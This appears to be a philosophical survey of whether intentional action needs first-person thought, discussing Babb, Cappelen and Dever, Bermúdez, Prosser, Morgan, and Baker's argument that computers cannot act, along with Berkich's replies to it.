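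Conflicts between intentions are harder for Baier and Hornsby to explain. Phoning Jill's mother at four and meeting Jill's boss at four conflict only if one person is to do both, since Jack could do one while Jill did the other. If the agent is not part of what she intends, they have to explain the conflict by the fact that the same person has both intentions. That fits the referee's observation that conflicts between different people's intentions make nobody irrational, but it means we can't detect a conflict by comparing the contents of the intentions alone.

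"Jill intends that Ayers Rock cease to exist" is also awkward for the view. A rock's ceasing to exist is not an act, so defenders of the view have to take the sentence to mean that Jill intends to destroy the rock or do something else that will get rid of it. This reading is very close to Babb's "see to it that". If there are worldly intentions, they are counterexamples to both views.

If people intend acts, their intentions still have a first-person element. When Ana decided that the tired woman in the glass was going home, she did not thereby intend the act of going home, because to intend an act is already to be set on doing it oneself. One can therefore agree with Babb that an intention has a special connection with the person who has it, but deny that it is always *about* that person.

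### "I intend that we paint the house"

Ana and Ben have agreed to paint a house together. Ana says, "I intend that we paint the house." Her intention isn't simply to paint the house, because she doesn't mean to do it alone, and part of what she intends is up to Ben.

"We" includes "I", so the sentence does have a first-person element. Suppose instead that Ana has seen a rota that gives the job to the two newest volunteers and hasn't realised that she is one of them. She may intend that the two newest volunteers paint the house, and may bring them sandwiches, but she wouldn't use "we" to express that intention.

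But if, as Babb argues, Jill can't intend that Jack go running because the decision is Jack's, it is hard to see how Ana can intend that she *and Ben* paint the house. Babb would say that Ana intends to see to it that they paint it, but this suggests that she is supervising Ben. A more modest translation would be that she intends to do her part in their painting it.

A conference talk, *I intend that we J* (2020), argues against the modest translation. "J" stands for any joint activity, and playing one's part means doing anything one regards as part of the activity or as helping to cause it. In one example, the speaker and his wife are selling their car. He has done everything he needed to do, but the sale has not gone through. He still intends that they sell the car, though he does not intend to do anything further. The same would be true of Ana if she painted the front of the house on Saturday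 and left the back for Ben to paint on Sunday.

The talk also criticised an argument from Kirk Ludwig's 2016 book on collective action, that intentions with a that-clause are really intentions to do something. A written reply to the talk, apparently by Ludwig himself, points out that a person acting alone can also still intend a result when he has nothing more to do. Someone who means to fill a cup puts it under the tap, turns the tap on, and still intends to fill the cup while the water runs. According to the reply, his intention has changed into a conditional one, to step in if something goes wrong. The man selling his car likewise intends to take further steps if the sale needs them. On this account, Ana's intention on Saturday night still concerns what she will do, for instance if Ben oversleeps.

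In another of the speaker's examples, his wife sells the car and he plays no part. According to the reply, it is doubtful that *they* have sold it. If the government seized the car and sold it to pay their taxes, the car would no longer be theirs, but nobody would say that they had sold it. If the couple had agreed that she would sell it for both of them, he played a part by agreeing.

The speaker accepts that someone who intends that we do something must be ready to respond in certain ways, for example by not adopting aims that conflict with that intention. But he denies that this readiness is a further intention. If every intention involved an intention to be ready in this way, that intention would involve another, and so on without end. Another participant objected that being ready to take any steps that prove necessary sounds very much like having a policy, and that Bratman counts policies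 as intentions.

Whether *I intend that we J* contains a counterexample depends on how to describe Ana's readiness to ring Ben. She may never have considered that he might oversleep, and it would be strange for her to have an intention about something she has never thought of. Ludwig could instead say that she has a general intention to do whatever turns out to be necessary. But that intention would be hard to distinguish from the mere readiness that the speaker describes, since Ana would behave the same way in either case.

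### Intending to act

Francescotti thinks that Babb's argument is unsound and its conclusion false. He doubts that every intention has a first-person ingredient. He also rejects a stronger claim, defended by José Luis Bermúdez, that explaining any action requires first-person content. But he finds that a claim like Babb's is true of a large class of intentional actions.

He calls an action an intention-to action if the agent's intending to act caused it. Ana performs one when she walks to the station because she intends to go home. Since he holds that intending to do something involves intending that one do it oneself, every intention-to action must come, at least in part, from a first-person thought.

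The result allows for intentional actions that are not intention-to actions. If Jill could destroy Ayers Rock by acting directly on an intention about the rock, she would not be acting because she intended *to* do anything. Companies may be another exception. Cappelen and Dever have argued that companies act without needing first-person thoughts. Francescotti replies that one can accept this and still hold that a company without such thoughts never performs an intention-to action.

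How much the exceptions weaken Babb's claim depends on how many there are. Morgan suspected that realistic human agents don't destroy rocks in the way he described, because they can say what they are doing as they do it. If Morgan was right, intention-to actions may include almost everything that people do intentionally, and Babb's mistake was to extend a claim that holds for nearly every human action to all possible agents.

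Millikan could accept this much and add that the thought Ana expresses with "I" contains a name. Baier and Hornsby would have to object earlier, to the step from "Ana intends to go home" to "Ana intends that she herself go home", unless they treat the longer sentence as a clumsy way of saying the shorter one.

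## Whether intentional action needs first-person thought

Babb argued from the content of intentions that intentional action requires first-person thought. Even if his argument fails, an action might depend on first-person thought in another way, for example through a first-person belief about where things are. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that intentional action must depend on first-person thought. They reject the claim that an explanation of an action is always incomplete unless it cites a first-person belief, desire or intention. Because that claim covers every possible action, one complete explanation that cites none of these would refute it.

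### François under the table

François is about to be shot, and he ducks under a table just in time. This is Cappelen and Dever's impersonal explanation:

- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- François desires that François not be shot.
- François believes that if François ducks under the table, François will not be shot.
- François ducks under the table.

The more usual explanation adds the linking belief "I am François", from which he infers "I am about to be shot". It also puts his desire and his belief about ducking in the first person.

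A waiter who is fond of François could have the same two beliefs and the same desire, yet would shout a warning instead of getting under the table. So something must explain why the last belief leads François, but not the waiter, to move. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever suggested that each agent has an "action inventory", the actions the agent can perform. An intention leads to action only when it matches something in that inventory. "François ducks under the table" is in François's inventory but not in the waiter's. Cappelen and Dever later regretted giving only this model, because readers took it for a theory of how people act. They had meant to show only that action could work this way.

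Dilip Ninan objects that some actions are in everyone's inventory of possible actions. If two walkers both believe that a bear is attacking one of them, A, then A curls up and the other runs, although both can curl up. Cappelen and Dever reply that no theory predicts every kind of action from beliefs and desires alone. Their own account predicts who will perform the action "A curls up", and they think this is enough for everyday explanations.

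Stephan Torre gives an example in which the same action is available to both people. David's trousers are on fire, and Susan, who is standing nearby, has a magical power to make him drop and roll, though she doesn't know it. She has the same impersonal beliefs and desires as David, but only David acts. One might say that Susan doesn't use her power because she doesn't believe she has it. Cappelen and Dever reply that people sometimes do things they believe they can't do, such as finishing a very long race. David, too, might drop and roll without believing that he can. They conclude that David and Susan could then share all their attitudes, including first-person ones, and still act differently. This is hard to accept, since David believes that his own trousers are on fire and Susan doesn't believe that hers are.

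Cappelen and Dever suggest that people use the abilities they are in the habit of using, and Susan is not in the habit of using magic. But habit doesn't explain what François would do if he lost his memory. He has been ducking all his life, yet if he read a note saying that somebody was about to shoot François, he would look around for François instead of ducking. He habitually ducks in response to thoughts he would express with "I" rather than with his name. Cappelen and Dever would call this a different case, because their François isn't confused about who he is. They complain that their opponents keep turning every example into one about mistaken identity.

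### Bermúdez's argument

José Luis Bermúdez (2017), in *Yes, Indexicals Really Are Essential*, argued that cases of mistaken identity do tell us something about people who aren't confused. His argument has three premises:

- An explanation does not capture an agent's reasoning if someone could have every attitude it cites and still not act.
- Someone who has every attitude in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes that she is not the person those attitudes are about.
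- For any impersonal explanation, someone could have all those attitudes and also believe that she is not that person.

He concludes that impersonal explanations are always incomplete. The explanation of François's action, for instance, doesn't say that he took himself to be François.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people ordinarily assume normal conditions when they explain actions. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes that there is water in the glass. She could have had the same desire and belief while tied to her chair, but that doesn't make the explanation incomplete. She also wouldn't have picked up the glass if she had believed that everyone on earth would be tortured as a result, but nobody thinks that the explanation must mention a belief that no torture would follow. Perhaps people also assume, when they explain an action, that the agent isn't confused about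 who she is.

Bermúdez also considered people who have no belief either way. Someone who has never thought that she might have won a raffle won't go to collect the prize. Cappelen and Dever compare her with an Alex who has never thought about torture and picks up the glass without hesitation. But this comparison supports Bermúdez, because Alex acts without having considered the matter and the raffle winner doesn't. Similarly, not believing that he was J. Johnson was enough to keep the man on the sheep farm from buying a ticket to New York. He didn't also have to believe that he was *not* J. Johnson. When people think of themselves by an ordinary name, then, they act partly because of the linking belief. Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they say that people use their hands without first considering whose hands they are.

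Bermúdez still needs to show that *every* impersonal explanation is incomplete, and some of them don't mention the agent at all. Cappelen and Dever's other example is about Herman and his daughter Nora:

- Herman believes that Nora is in danger.
- Herman desires that Nora not be hurt.
- Herman believes that if the door is closed, Nora will be safe.
- Herman closes the door.

According to Bermúdez's second premise, Herman will not close the door if he believes that he isn't the person these attitudes are about. But they are about Nora, and as Morgan points out, Herman should believe that he isn't Nora. Bermúdez could say that a line is missing, one stating Herman's desire that he himself close the door. Morgan agrees that concern for Nora might lead Herman to have this desire, but sees no reason why it must. Herman's nervous system might select the means of closing the door, as Jill's did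 when she pressed the button to destroy Ayers Rock. To rule this out, Bermúdez would need an account of which actions people can perform directly, and he doesn't give one.

Cappelen and Dever also imagine two worlds in which a god causes every movement. In one, a helpful god sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger and wants François to be safe. In the other, a less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François". Cappelen and Dever hold that François acts in both worlds. One may doubt that he is acting if a god has to read his mind and move him, but they suggest making the god less like another agent and more like a law of nature. If they are right, even the need for a linking belief depends on how thoughts happen to cause movements.

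### The regress argument

An explanation can be good without including every belief the agent acted on. Prosser gives the example of his own journey from St Andrews to London. He went because he had been invited to give a talk there and wanted to give it, but he needed many more specific beliefs along the way. Likewise, the explanation of Herman's action leaves out where the door was, but he had to know which way to go.

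Prosser argues that this kind of information has to come in a special form. He imagines a creature that lives on a line and eats objects called Os, which it catches by shooting out its tongue when an O is exactly one metre away. Another animal that wanted to predict this would normally have to find out where both the creature and the O are. The creature needs only its distance to the O, which it might get from an echo. Seeing itself in a mirror as well would not help it catch anything.

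Prosser calls the creature's representation of the distance "first-person redundant" because it is about how something is related to the creature, but the creature doesn't need to represent itself. People rely on such representations when they see that a cup is near, or feel that a suitcase is heavy without comparing its weight with their own strength.

He writes R(*S*, *o*) for the information that *S* stands in relation R to an object *o*, in a form that anyone could have. R({*S*}, *o*) is the same information in the first-person redundant form. For Herman, these might be "The door is to Herman's left" and "The door is to the left". Applied to Herman, Prosser's argument runs as follows:

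1. To act on the door, Herman needs information about how he stands to it.
2. Suppose he has this information only in the form R(Herman, door), "The door is to Herman's left".
3. Anyone else with this information would have to get Herman to move in order to close the door. Herman is in the same position, so he too would have to act on Herman.
4. To act on Herman, he needs information about how he stands to Herman.
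5. If he has that information only in a form that anyone could have, he is back at step 3 and needs further information.
6. The regress stops only when he has some information in the first-person redundant form.
7. So Herman cannot close the door without a first-person redundant representation.

People occasionally have to act on themselves before they can act on anything else. At 19, Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position from the neck down, though he was not paralysed. With great difficulty, he learned to control his body by watching it. Prosser suggests that Waterman may lack the usual awareness of his relation to his own limbs.

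Prosser's regress resembles the one in the hall, where every new description of Ana needed another linking belief. The regress in the hall ended with "I", but Prosser's ends with a state that contains no term for the agent. He agrees with Cappelen and Dever that indexicality is not what makes such a state essential. Words like "I" and "here" matter because their users normally have states of this kind. The creature on the line has them too, though it presumably cannot think of itself as itself. So even if Prosser's argument works, it does not show that an agent needs first-person thought in that sense.

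Cappelen and Dever's robot, Robbie, seems to be a counterexample to step 3. Robbie has a map with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth, on which he is one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, he finds the book nearest to R and runs the motors that reduce the distance between them. He calculates that distance from R's position and the book's, so the map is not first-person redundant, yet he reaches the book. Cappelen and Dever then give him goals in the form of target maps, and see no reason to deny that he acts.

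Prosser could reply that the regress ends with the commands Robbie's program sends to his motors, such as "forward", rather than with the map. These commands don't specify whose motors should turn. They move Robbie because they are in him, whereas another robot with the same map would have to push Robbie to move him. Prosser allows that the state that ends the regress may be below the level of conscious thought.

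But Cappelen and Dever would deny that such a command has to represent Robbie's relation to anything. They think philosophers often confuse what an action depends on with what the agent represents. To catch a high ball, a fielder has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. He doesn't need beliefs about tangents, or even an unconscious representation of them, as long as his visual system responds to this quantity in the right way.

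Both sides can therefore accept that something in an agent connects information about the surroundings with the agent's own body, without first identifying whose body it is. They disagree about whether this is a representation or just part of how the agent is built. Cappelen and Dever describe a simpler Robbie, with arms fixed in one place, who tracks only the objects around him and acts when they reach certain positions. This robot is much like the creature that eats Os, but Cappelen and Dever use it as evidence that action needs no first-person representation, while Prosser uses the creature to explain what the essential kind of representation is.

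Prosser has a further reason to speak of representation in human beings. People ask themselves whether they can reach something with their left hand, or whether they need to bend down to get through a doorway. They couldn't deliberate about such things if the information were only built into their nervous systems.

### Intentions satisfied by accident

Prosser's argument is about the information that guides a movement. In *Accidentally about me*, Morgan argues that the intention behind the movement must also be first-personal. His example of an intention about Josh Dever's favourite author, which Ruth Millikan satisfies by luck, is part of a general argument that starts from knowledge.

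Morgan borrows a case from Richard Kimberly Heck. Eric Blair, who wrote *1984* under the name George Orwell, loses his memory and goes to a hospital, where his doctor, Tony, happens to name him "George Orwell". Alex then tells her that George Orwell wrote *1984*, meaning the novelist. If Tony concludes that her patient wrote *1984*, her belief is true but isn't knowledge, because although Alex's remark is a good source of information about the novelist, it is an accident that Tony's belief is about the same man.

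Morgan finds the same kind of accident in an intention with a name in place of "I". Suppose Ana takes a step backward, acting only on an intention she would express as "Ana will take a step backward". The name refers to her because her parents gave it to her, but her legs move because the intention is hers. She has done what the intention required only because the person with that name happens to be the person who had the intention.

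Choosing a description that could never have fitted anyone else would not help. Morgan considers "the fusion of E and S", where E and S are the egg and sperm that Millikan came from. Perhaps nobody else could have come from them, but nothing about the description ensures that an intention containing it will move the person it describes. By contrast, when Ana has a first-person intention to step back, the fact that the intention is hers settles both who has to step back and whose legs move.

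Morgan thinks the conclusion holds on two theories of intentional action. Some philosophers, including Anscombe, hold that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Morgan argues that this knowledge has to be first-personal for the same reason that Tony's belief isn't knowledge. Others hold only that an intention must cause the action in the right way. Morgan says they too should accept that an action isn't intentional if it matches the intention by luck. The case of the man with the carbon copies, who acts intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding, therefore need not defeat the argument.

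The argument relies on the fact that people's intentions act directly on their own bodies and not on other people's. Morgan claims only that this holds in our world and in worlds at all like it. If a god made people move whenever they had an intention about themselves, under whatever name, Ana would no longer need luck to satisfy an intention about "Ana". So the argument applies only to human beings and agents like them.

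The argument also applies only to intentions about the agent, as Morgan says. If Herman merely intends that the door be closed, his intention can't be about him by accident, because it isn't about him at all. Morgan tries to cover such cases using Ofra Magidor's example of giving money to Oxfam. Suppose a donor's nervous system selects the means of getting money to Oxfam, as it selects the movement of her shoulder blade. It would still have to issue a command that is satisfied only if *she* donates, and the command would have to be about her because it is hers. Morgan adds that the state must be a conscious intention and not just such a command. Someone who lifts her hand may have no idea which muscles she used, but it isn't believable that someone who has just donated to Oxfam would have no idea how the money got there.

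This shows that Magidor would normally know how she had given the money, but not that she had to know this to give it intentionally. Elsewhere Morgan takes seriously the contentious possibility that people sometimes act without any desire or intention about themselves.

### The meeting at 3 p.m.

Morgan thinks that Bermúdez's argument succeeds if "now" replaces "I". In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, he considers a case in which he wants to go to a meeting at 3 p.m. If he doesn't believe that it is now 3 p.m., he won't set off, just as François won't duck if he doesn't believe that he is François. But Morgan argues that the replies available in François's case don't work here.

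One reply was that some explanations, like the one about Herman and Nora, don't mention the agent. The corresponding explanation for time would cite only desires that don't mention the time of action. A desire at three o'clock to attend a meeting at four won't make anyone leave at three. Someone might want to attend a meeting at any time at all, but agents who had only desires like that would not do well, and they would still have to set off at some particular moment. Morgan doesn't see how the nervous system could select that moment by itself. It can learn which movements close a door because people close doors repeatedly, but 3 p.m. on 24 August 2017 comes only once, so it can't learn that setting off then is a way of getting to a meeting.

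The other reply, Millikan's, was that the thought people express with "I" contains a name. Her self-name leads to action because she can reuse it throughout her life. A name for a single moment could not lead to action this way, since it would be useful only once. If a person uses the same mental word at 3 p.m. and at 8 p.m., and it refers each time to the moment of use, then it is an indexical.

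Cappelen and Dever could still object to the opening premise, which Morgan takes from Bermúdez, by saying that we assume people know what time it is when we explain their actions. This is less plausible than the corresponding claim about identity, because people lose track of the time every day but hardly anyone forgets who they are. Ana can go on believing all day that she is Ana, but her beliefs about the time have to keep changing.

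Morgan traces the difference to what agents are. An agent exists at many times and has to choose a time for each action, but doesn't exist "over agents", so Ana never has to choose which of several people to act through. In this paper he claims only that thoughts about the present are essential, and leaves open whether thoughts about oneself are too.

This may still be too strong. The creature on the line shoots out its tongue when an O comes within reach, and nothing in it has to represent the present moment. Morgan asks how the nervous system could get someone moving at 3 p.m. without an instruction that involves "now". But an alarm clock set for three rings at three because its mechanism has reached a certain state, and muscles can respond to a command as soon as it arrives, even if the command doesn't mention a time. Morgan's argument is more persuasive about plans, since someone who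 decides in the morning to leave at three needs some way of finding out that it is three. Jumping back from a passing car doesn't require knowing what time it is, and may not require thinking of the moment as "now" either.

### Companies

Companies also act, according to Cappelen and Dever. Apple gives its new iPhone an edge-to-edge screen because it wants a larger market share and believes the screen will attract Samsung's customers. What Apple believes depends on how it is organised. It knows what Samsung earned last year if the figure is in its files, or if an employee whose job is to follow Samsung's earnings knows it. If that employee also knows what IBM earned, but this isn't part of the job, Apple doesn't know it. A company could therefore be organised so that it couldn't have beliefs about itself as itself. Apple also doesn't need to know where it is to give a phone a new screen.

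Apple's engineers do have first-person thoughts. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar point about an imaginary chief executive whose assistants fetch everything he wants, so that he never has to know where anything is. Even if the assistants need first-person beliefs, he doesn't, so he is still a counterexample to the claim that an agent needs them to act. Cappelen and Dever doubt that it would be interesting if every action merely required somebody somewhere to have a first-person thought. But it would matter here, because if Apple could do nothing without employees who think in the first person, its example would show that the thought need not belong to the agent, but not that action is possible without it.

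It also isn't obvious that companies lack first-person attitudes. Cappelen and Dever say that Apple "wants to win" a larger share, and an infinitive after "want" normally implies that the subject thinks of itself in the first person. This could just be a habit of speech. But suppose a company cuts its prices to ruin a small competitor, not realizing that it bought that firm the year before. It stops when an accountant says, "That's us." The company is in the same position as Perry's shopper, and what it learns seems to be a first-person plural fact. A company that couldn't recognize such facts might still act, but it would sometimes compete against itself.

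Apple is a counterexample to the claim about all possible agents only if companies literally have beliefs and desires, and none of the beliefs and desires Apple acts on is first-personal. Both points are disputable. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about them, Apple acts through thousands of people, so its case is weak evidence about what one person needs in order to close a door.

### Which claim survives

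Cappelen and Dever say that their opponents tend to retreat from a claim about all possible agents to one about human beings. They insist that philosophers have often defended the stronger claim. Nobody discussed here has established it. Bermúdez's argument doesn't cover explanations that leave the agent out, and Morgan's depends on how human intentions cause movements. Prosser doesn't assert the stronger claim. Since specifying something is itself an action, he wonders whether even a god who acted just by specifying a state of the world would need some awareness of its own relation to what it was doing, but he doesn't rest his case on this.

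The claim that every intentional action by a human being requires a first-person *intention* remains unproven. It would be false if Herman could close the door intending only that the door be closed. Cappelen and Dever hold that research on how the brain produces action would have to settle such questions. They guess, admittedly from the armchair, that much human action is impersonal. They think that a driver whose car skids corrects its course directly, not by a separate action of turning the wheel.

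Even if they are right about the driver, she still has to see that the car is sliding to the left. Knowing only that it was sliding to the left of a woman with a certain name would not help her. So this example doesn't refute Prosser's claim about a class of actions that includes nearly everything people do by moving their bodies. For these actions, an agent needs information about her surroundings in a form that doesn't require her to identify herself.

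This is less than thinking of oneself as oneself, which people need to do when their reasons for acting depend on who they are. Ana can walk towards the hall door because she sees it in front of her, but she would not go home as part of her plan to clear the building unless she linked the plan to herself with the belief "I am the only person in the hall".

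## Baker's argument that computers cannot act

Cappelen and Dever saw no reason to deny that their robot Robbie acts when he puts a book on a table. Lynne Rudder Baker had offered a reason more than thirty years earlier. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker argued that a machine can't do anything intentionally, however sophisticated its behaviour, because it can't think of itself in the first person. (Babb assumed a contrast of this kind when he wrote of a "mere computer".) She set the argument out like this:

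- An agent must be able to form intentions.
- Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
- Machines have no such perspective.
- So machines are not agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so everything depends on whether the premises are true.

### Agents, intentions and "I"

Baker takes it as true by definition that agents can form intentions. Some philosophers would reject this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems that beings incapable of intentional action can also be genuine agents. Baker doesn't require agents to put their intentions into words. Someone may intend to get to a lecture on time without ever saying so, even to themselves. But a being that could not think "I'm going to get there on time" would not be an agent in her sense.

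Baker connects intentions with "I" because she follows Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". This "I" can't be short for a name or a description. When Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius, the description "the killer of Laius" fits him, but he isn't thinking of himself in the first person, and he has no intention of giving himself up. Baker calls the first-person perspective irreducible because no third-person way of thinking about oneself amounts to it.

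She adds that an intention depends on other first-person beliefs. Woodrow Wilson intended to make the world safe for democracy, so he must have believed that he himself could influence other nations. He also can't have believed that his own future was settled whatever he intended. If Wilson had forgotten who he was, he might have believed that President Wilson's future was settled and still made plans of his own.

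Baker also connects the first-person perspective with the ability to conceive of one's thoughts as one's own. A being without this perspective might be conscious that the sky is blue, but it could not think "I am now thinking that the sky is blue". She compares this ability with Kant's dictum that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. She holds that anything that can think is self-conscious if and only if it can refer to itself in the irreducible first-person way.

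For the sake of argument, Baker allows that a computer has thoughts in the weak sense that it has internal states with propositional content, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that Smith believes this. Denying that computers think would have been an easier way to reach her conclusion, but she claims only that none of these states has a content that requires "I".

### Why machines are supposed to lack the first person

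When a computer prints "I am in state S", "I" refers to the computer. Baker compares this to a bottle of poison labeled "Don't drink me". "Me" refers to the poison, but nobody supposes that the poison has a view of itself. She thinks that a machine's producing the word "I" is no more evidence that it has a first-person perspective than its producing the word "pain" is evidence that it has feelings.

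Baker thinks it is unreasonable to ask what evidence would be enough to show that a machine has a first-person perspective. To avoid circularity, a list of sufficient conditions would have to describe the machine in third-person terms, without using "it itself" to report its thoughts. But the case of J. Johnson, who believed that he himself was wealthy and that J. Johnson was poor, shows that such descriptions leave out the first person. A Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human by conversation, would at best show that judges make mistakes. Baker says she is not arguing that we could never be justified in attributing a first-person perspective to a machine.

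Baker argues that nobody could program a computer to have a first-person perspective. A program is a set of instructions for transforming separate items of input according to rules, so a programmer would need to find suitable input and rules that turn it into "I"-thoughts. Baker doubts that the input is available, because she agrees with Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, that facts get their relevance from situations that nobody can fully describe in rules.

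Baker thinks the rules are an even greater problem, since people don't have any either. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man and his party at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was the killer of Laius. No amount of third-person information about himself compels someone to make the shift to first-person knowledge, and people make the shift in such varied circumstances that Baker considers it futile to look for rules governing it. She reasons that if people who are already self-conscious have no rules for acquiring more "I"-thoughts, there can hardly be rules for acquiring the ability to have them.

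Some philosophers, including Keith Gunderson, would accept this and still say that future hardware might give computers what programming cannot. Baker replies that a computer would then have to be able to be in a situation like Johnson's, which we can't describe without first-person language. She doesn't believe any computer could be, because people are immune to misidentifying themselves in reports such as "I have heartburn", and computers aren't. If Smith says this, she may in fact be having a mild heart attack, but she can't have mistaken somebody else for herself, so nobody could correct her by saying that the heartburn is Ralph's.

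Baker contrasts Smith with a computer called Q, which answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q distinguishes correctly between Q and R in its third-person answers, but when a question calls for a first-person answer, it always answers as if it were R. Someone could certainly build a computer that misuses "I", but it doesn't follow that every computer must be liable to do so. The example is also hard to reconcile with the label on the poison. If a computer's "I" always refers to the computer that prints it, then Q has referred to itself and said something false, just as a man who believes he is de Gaulle does when he says "I was born in Lille".

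### From "are not" to "cannot be"

Even if every premise is true, the argument as Baker lists it shows only that machines are not agents, which leaves open whether someone will build a machine agent next year. But her title is about what computers *can't* do, and her last sentence concludes that a computer "can never have a will of its own". Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, points out that for this conclusion she needs the stronger premise that machines *necessarily* lack an irreducible first-person perspective. He reconstructs her case for it as follows:

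- If machines could have a first-person perspective, it could result from transforming input according to rules.
- If it could result in this way, some amount of third-person information would compel a shift to first-person knowledge.
- No amount of third-person information compels this shift.
- So machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective.

The claim that no amount of third-person information compels the shift is very plausible. Torre and Weber argued similarly that Ana could not work out from a complete list of objective truths that she was the person in the hall. But the claim is true of people too, and Baker arrived at it by thinking about them. Since people have first-person thoughts, they must have got them some way other than by deriving them from third-person information. Baker agrees that the first-person perspective, whatever its origin, did not begin with an inference.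 So a machine's inability to make the inference doesn't distinguish it from Oedipus. To show that machines necessarily lack the perspective, she would have to show that they can't start with it the way people apparently do.

Baker's argument fails at the step from rules to information. It treats running a program as drawing conclusions from a list of facts, which is only one of the things a program can do. Suppose Ana is getting cold. Being cold leads her to think "I'm cold" without first reasoning that Ana Silva is cold and that she is Ana Silva. She could conform to the rule "When cold, think 'I'm cold'" without any information about who she is. An engineer can write a rule of the same form for a robot, so that a low battery puts the robot into a state that sends it to its charger. The robot doesn't first have to find out which robot has the low battery. One may well doubt that the resulting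 state is an "I"-thought, but the gap between third-person information and "I"-thoughts gives no reason to doubt it, because the robot didn't have to infer one from the other.

Baker's later account of human beings makes the premise harder to defend. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, she has no doubt that something in her brain makes her first-person thoughts possible, or that natural selection produced the capacity for them. She denies only that knowing about the mechanism could replace knowing about what it makes possible. On this view, scientists could describe the mechanism entirely in the third person, but not the resulting thoughts. The first-person perspective can therefore be irreducible even if a mechanism produces it, and Baker would need a separate reason for thinking that an electronic mechanism couldn't. Owen Flanagan (2015), reviewing her 2013 book of the same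 title, goes further and holds that conscious mental states are brain states with both an objective and a subjective side.

### The toy car

Berkich objects to the stronger premise on different grounds. He recalls a wind-up toy car that came with a set of plastic disks, each with a different pattern of notches around its edge. When a child fitted a disk to the car, the notches moved a lever that steered the wheels, so each disk sent the car along a different route. He thinks Baker's argument treats every computer as a more complicated version of this car, with no information except what its programmer has put into it.

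With many machines, nobody need have foreseen what they would do or put the relevant information into them. Some have sensors, as the car would if it could detect obstacles by their echoes and notch its own disk to steer round them. Some learn by trial and error. Engineers can also produce programs by copying code with random changes and keeping the versions that work best, or write programs that write other programs. Berkich quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that people write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's.

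This shows that a machine can have information its programmer never had. It doesn't answer Baker, whose claim was about any *amount* of third-person information, whatever its source. A robot that learned from its own camera that robot Q was near a wall would have the same third-person information as one whose programmer had supplied it. Berkich's examples help only if some of the information machines gather isn't in third-person form. The car with the echo detector may be such a case. It uses an echo to detect an obstacle ahead, and "ahead" doesn't specify which car the obstacle is ahead of. Prosser would call a representation like this first-person redundant, and he thinks an agent needs such representations to act on things around it. But having one falls short of thinking of oneself as oneself, which is what Baker's premise is about.

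*Baker's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, suggests that Baker asks the wrong question, and that whether a programmer could write a first-person perspective matters less than whether one is computable, that is, whether it could arise from small, precise steps. The page adds that nobody has any idea how to find out, but that there is a presumption against computability because the problem seems to be part of the intractable problem of machine consciousness.

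The presumption is weaker than it looks. In 1981 Baker deliberately defined the ability to conceive of one's thoughts as one's own in a weak sense, as having internal states with irreducible first-person content, and she made no appeal to what it is like to be in them. Defending her premise now by saying that computers aren't conscious may succeed, but she had set aside that kind of objection to give machines the benefit of the doubt.

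### Davidson's account of acting with an intention

Berkich thinks the best reply is to leave consciousness alone and deny that forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective. Baker took this requirement from Castañeda's account of intending. Donald Davidson offered another analysis, which doesn't mention "I". In Berkich's statement of it, someone does A with the intention of doing B if and only if

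1. she has a favourable attitude towards actions of type B,
2. she believes that by doing A she will do B, and
3. this attitude and this belief cause her, in the right way, to do A with the intention of doing B.

For example, Ana presses a switch with the intention of turning off the hall lights. She is in favour of turning them off and believes that pressing the switch will do it, and this attitude and belief together lead her to press it.

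The words "in the right way" exclude lucky accidents. Suppose a man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London". The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. The man's attitude and belief caused him to board, but he ends up where he wanted to be only by chance. So it isn't enough for the right attitudes to cause an action that turns out as the agent hoped.

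Baker has an obvious answer, as Berkich recognises. According to the analysis, Ana believes that by pressing the switch *she* will turn off the lights. This "she" looks like a quasi-indicator, so Ana would express the belief as "By pressing this, I'll turn off the lights." If so, the analysis still includes the first-person perspective, but in a belief instead of the intention.

Berkich replies that we can take the belief as *de re*, that is, as about a particular thing, however the believer thinks of it. The agent would then need only to believe, of the individual that is in fact itself, that this individual will do B by doing A. A machine could do this by representing itself, without being self-conscious. But this requirement is too weak. Suppose Ana sees a woman reflected in dark glass, with her hand beside a switch, and without recognizing herself, believes that the woman can turn off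 the lights by pressing it. The woman is Ana, so Ana has the *de re* belief, and she also wants the lights off. Yet she may well call out to the woman to press the switch instead of moving her own hand.

Berkich makes a more promising remark in passing. He says that in forming an intention, he simply believes that doing A does B, and so he does A. That belief does not mention him, as "I" or by any other name. Ana would believe only that pressing the switch turns off the lights, and she would press it because this belief and the wish to have the lights off are hers. This is close to Baier and Hornsby's view that people intend acts, and it contains no pronoun for Baker's argument to rely on. Like other explanations that leave out the agent, it might explain how Ana turns off the lights, but it would not explain how she comes to obey a notice saying that the last person in the hall must do so.

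### The caveman's tree

Berkich supports his view with the example of Thog, a caveman who meets a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger", the delay of a few seconds would probably kill him. Berkich concludes that Castañeda's account makes intending too difficult even for human beings.

Neither Castañeda nor Baker held that people recite their intentions to themselves before acting, which is the view the story would refute. For them, intending is a dispositional state, and Baker's person on the way to a lecture never puts the intention into words. Thog could accept "I to climb" in the time it takes to start climbing. On Castañeda's account, accepting the thought sets him climbing, so he doesn't need extra time to accept it beforehand.

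Thog's case raises the question of how much first-person thought his climbing requires. He must register that the tiger is close and the tree is within reach. He would not have climbed if he had thought the tiger was close to someone in the next valley. But "tiger close, tree there" may be enough, in which case he doesn't have to think of himself at all. To show that it is enough, one has to consider what his state must represent, and his lack of time doesn't settle that.

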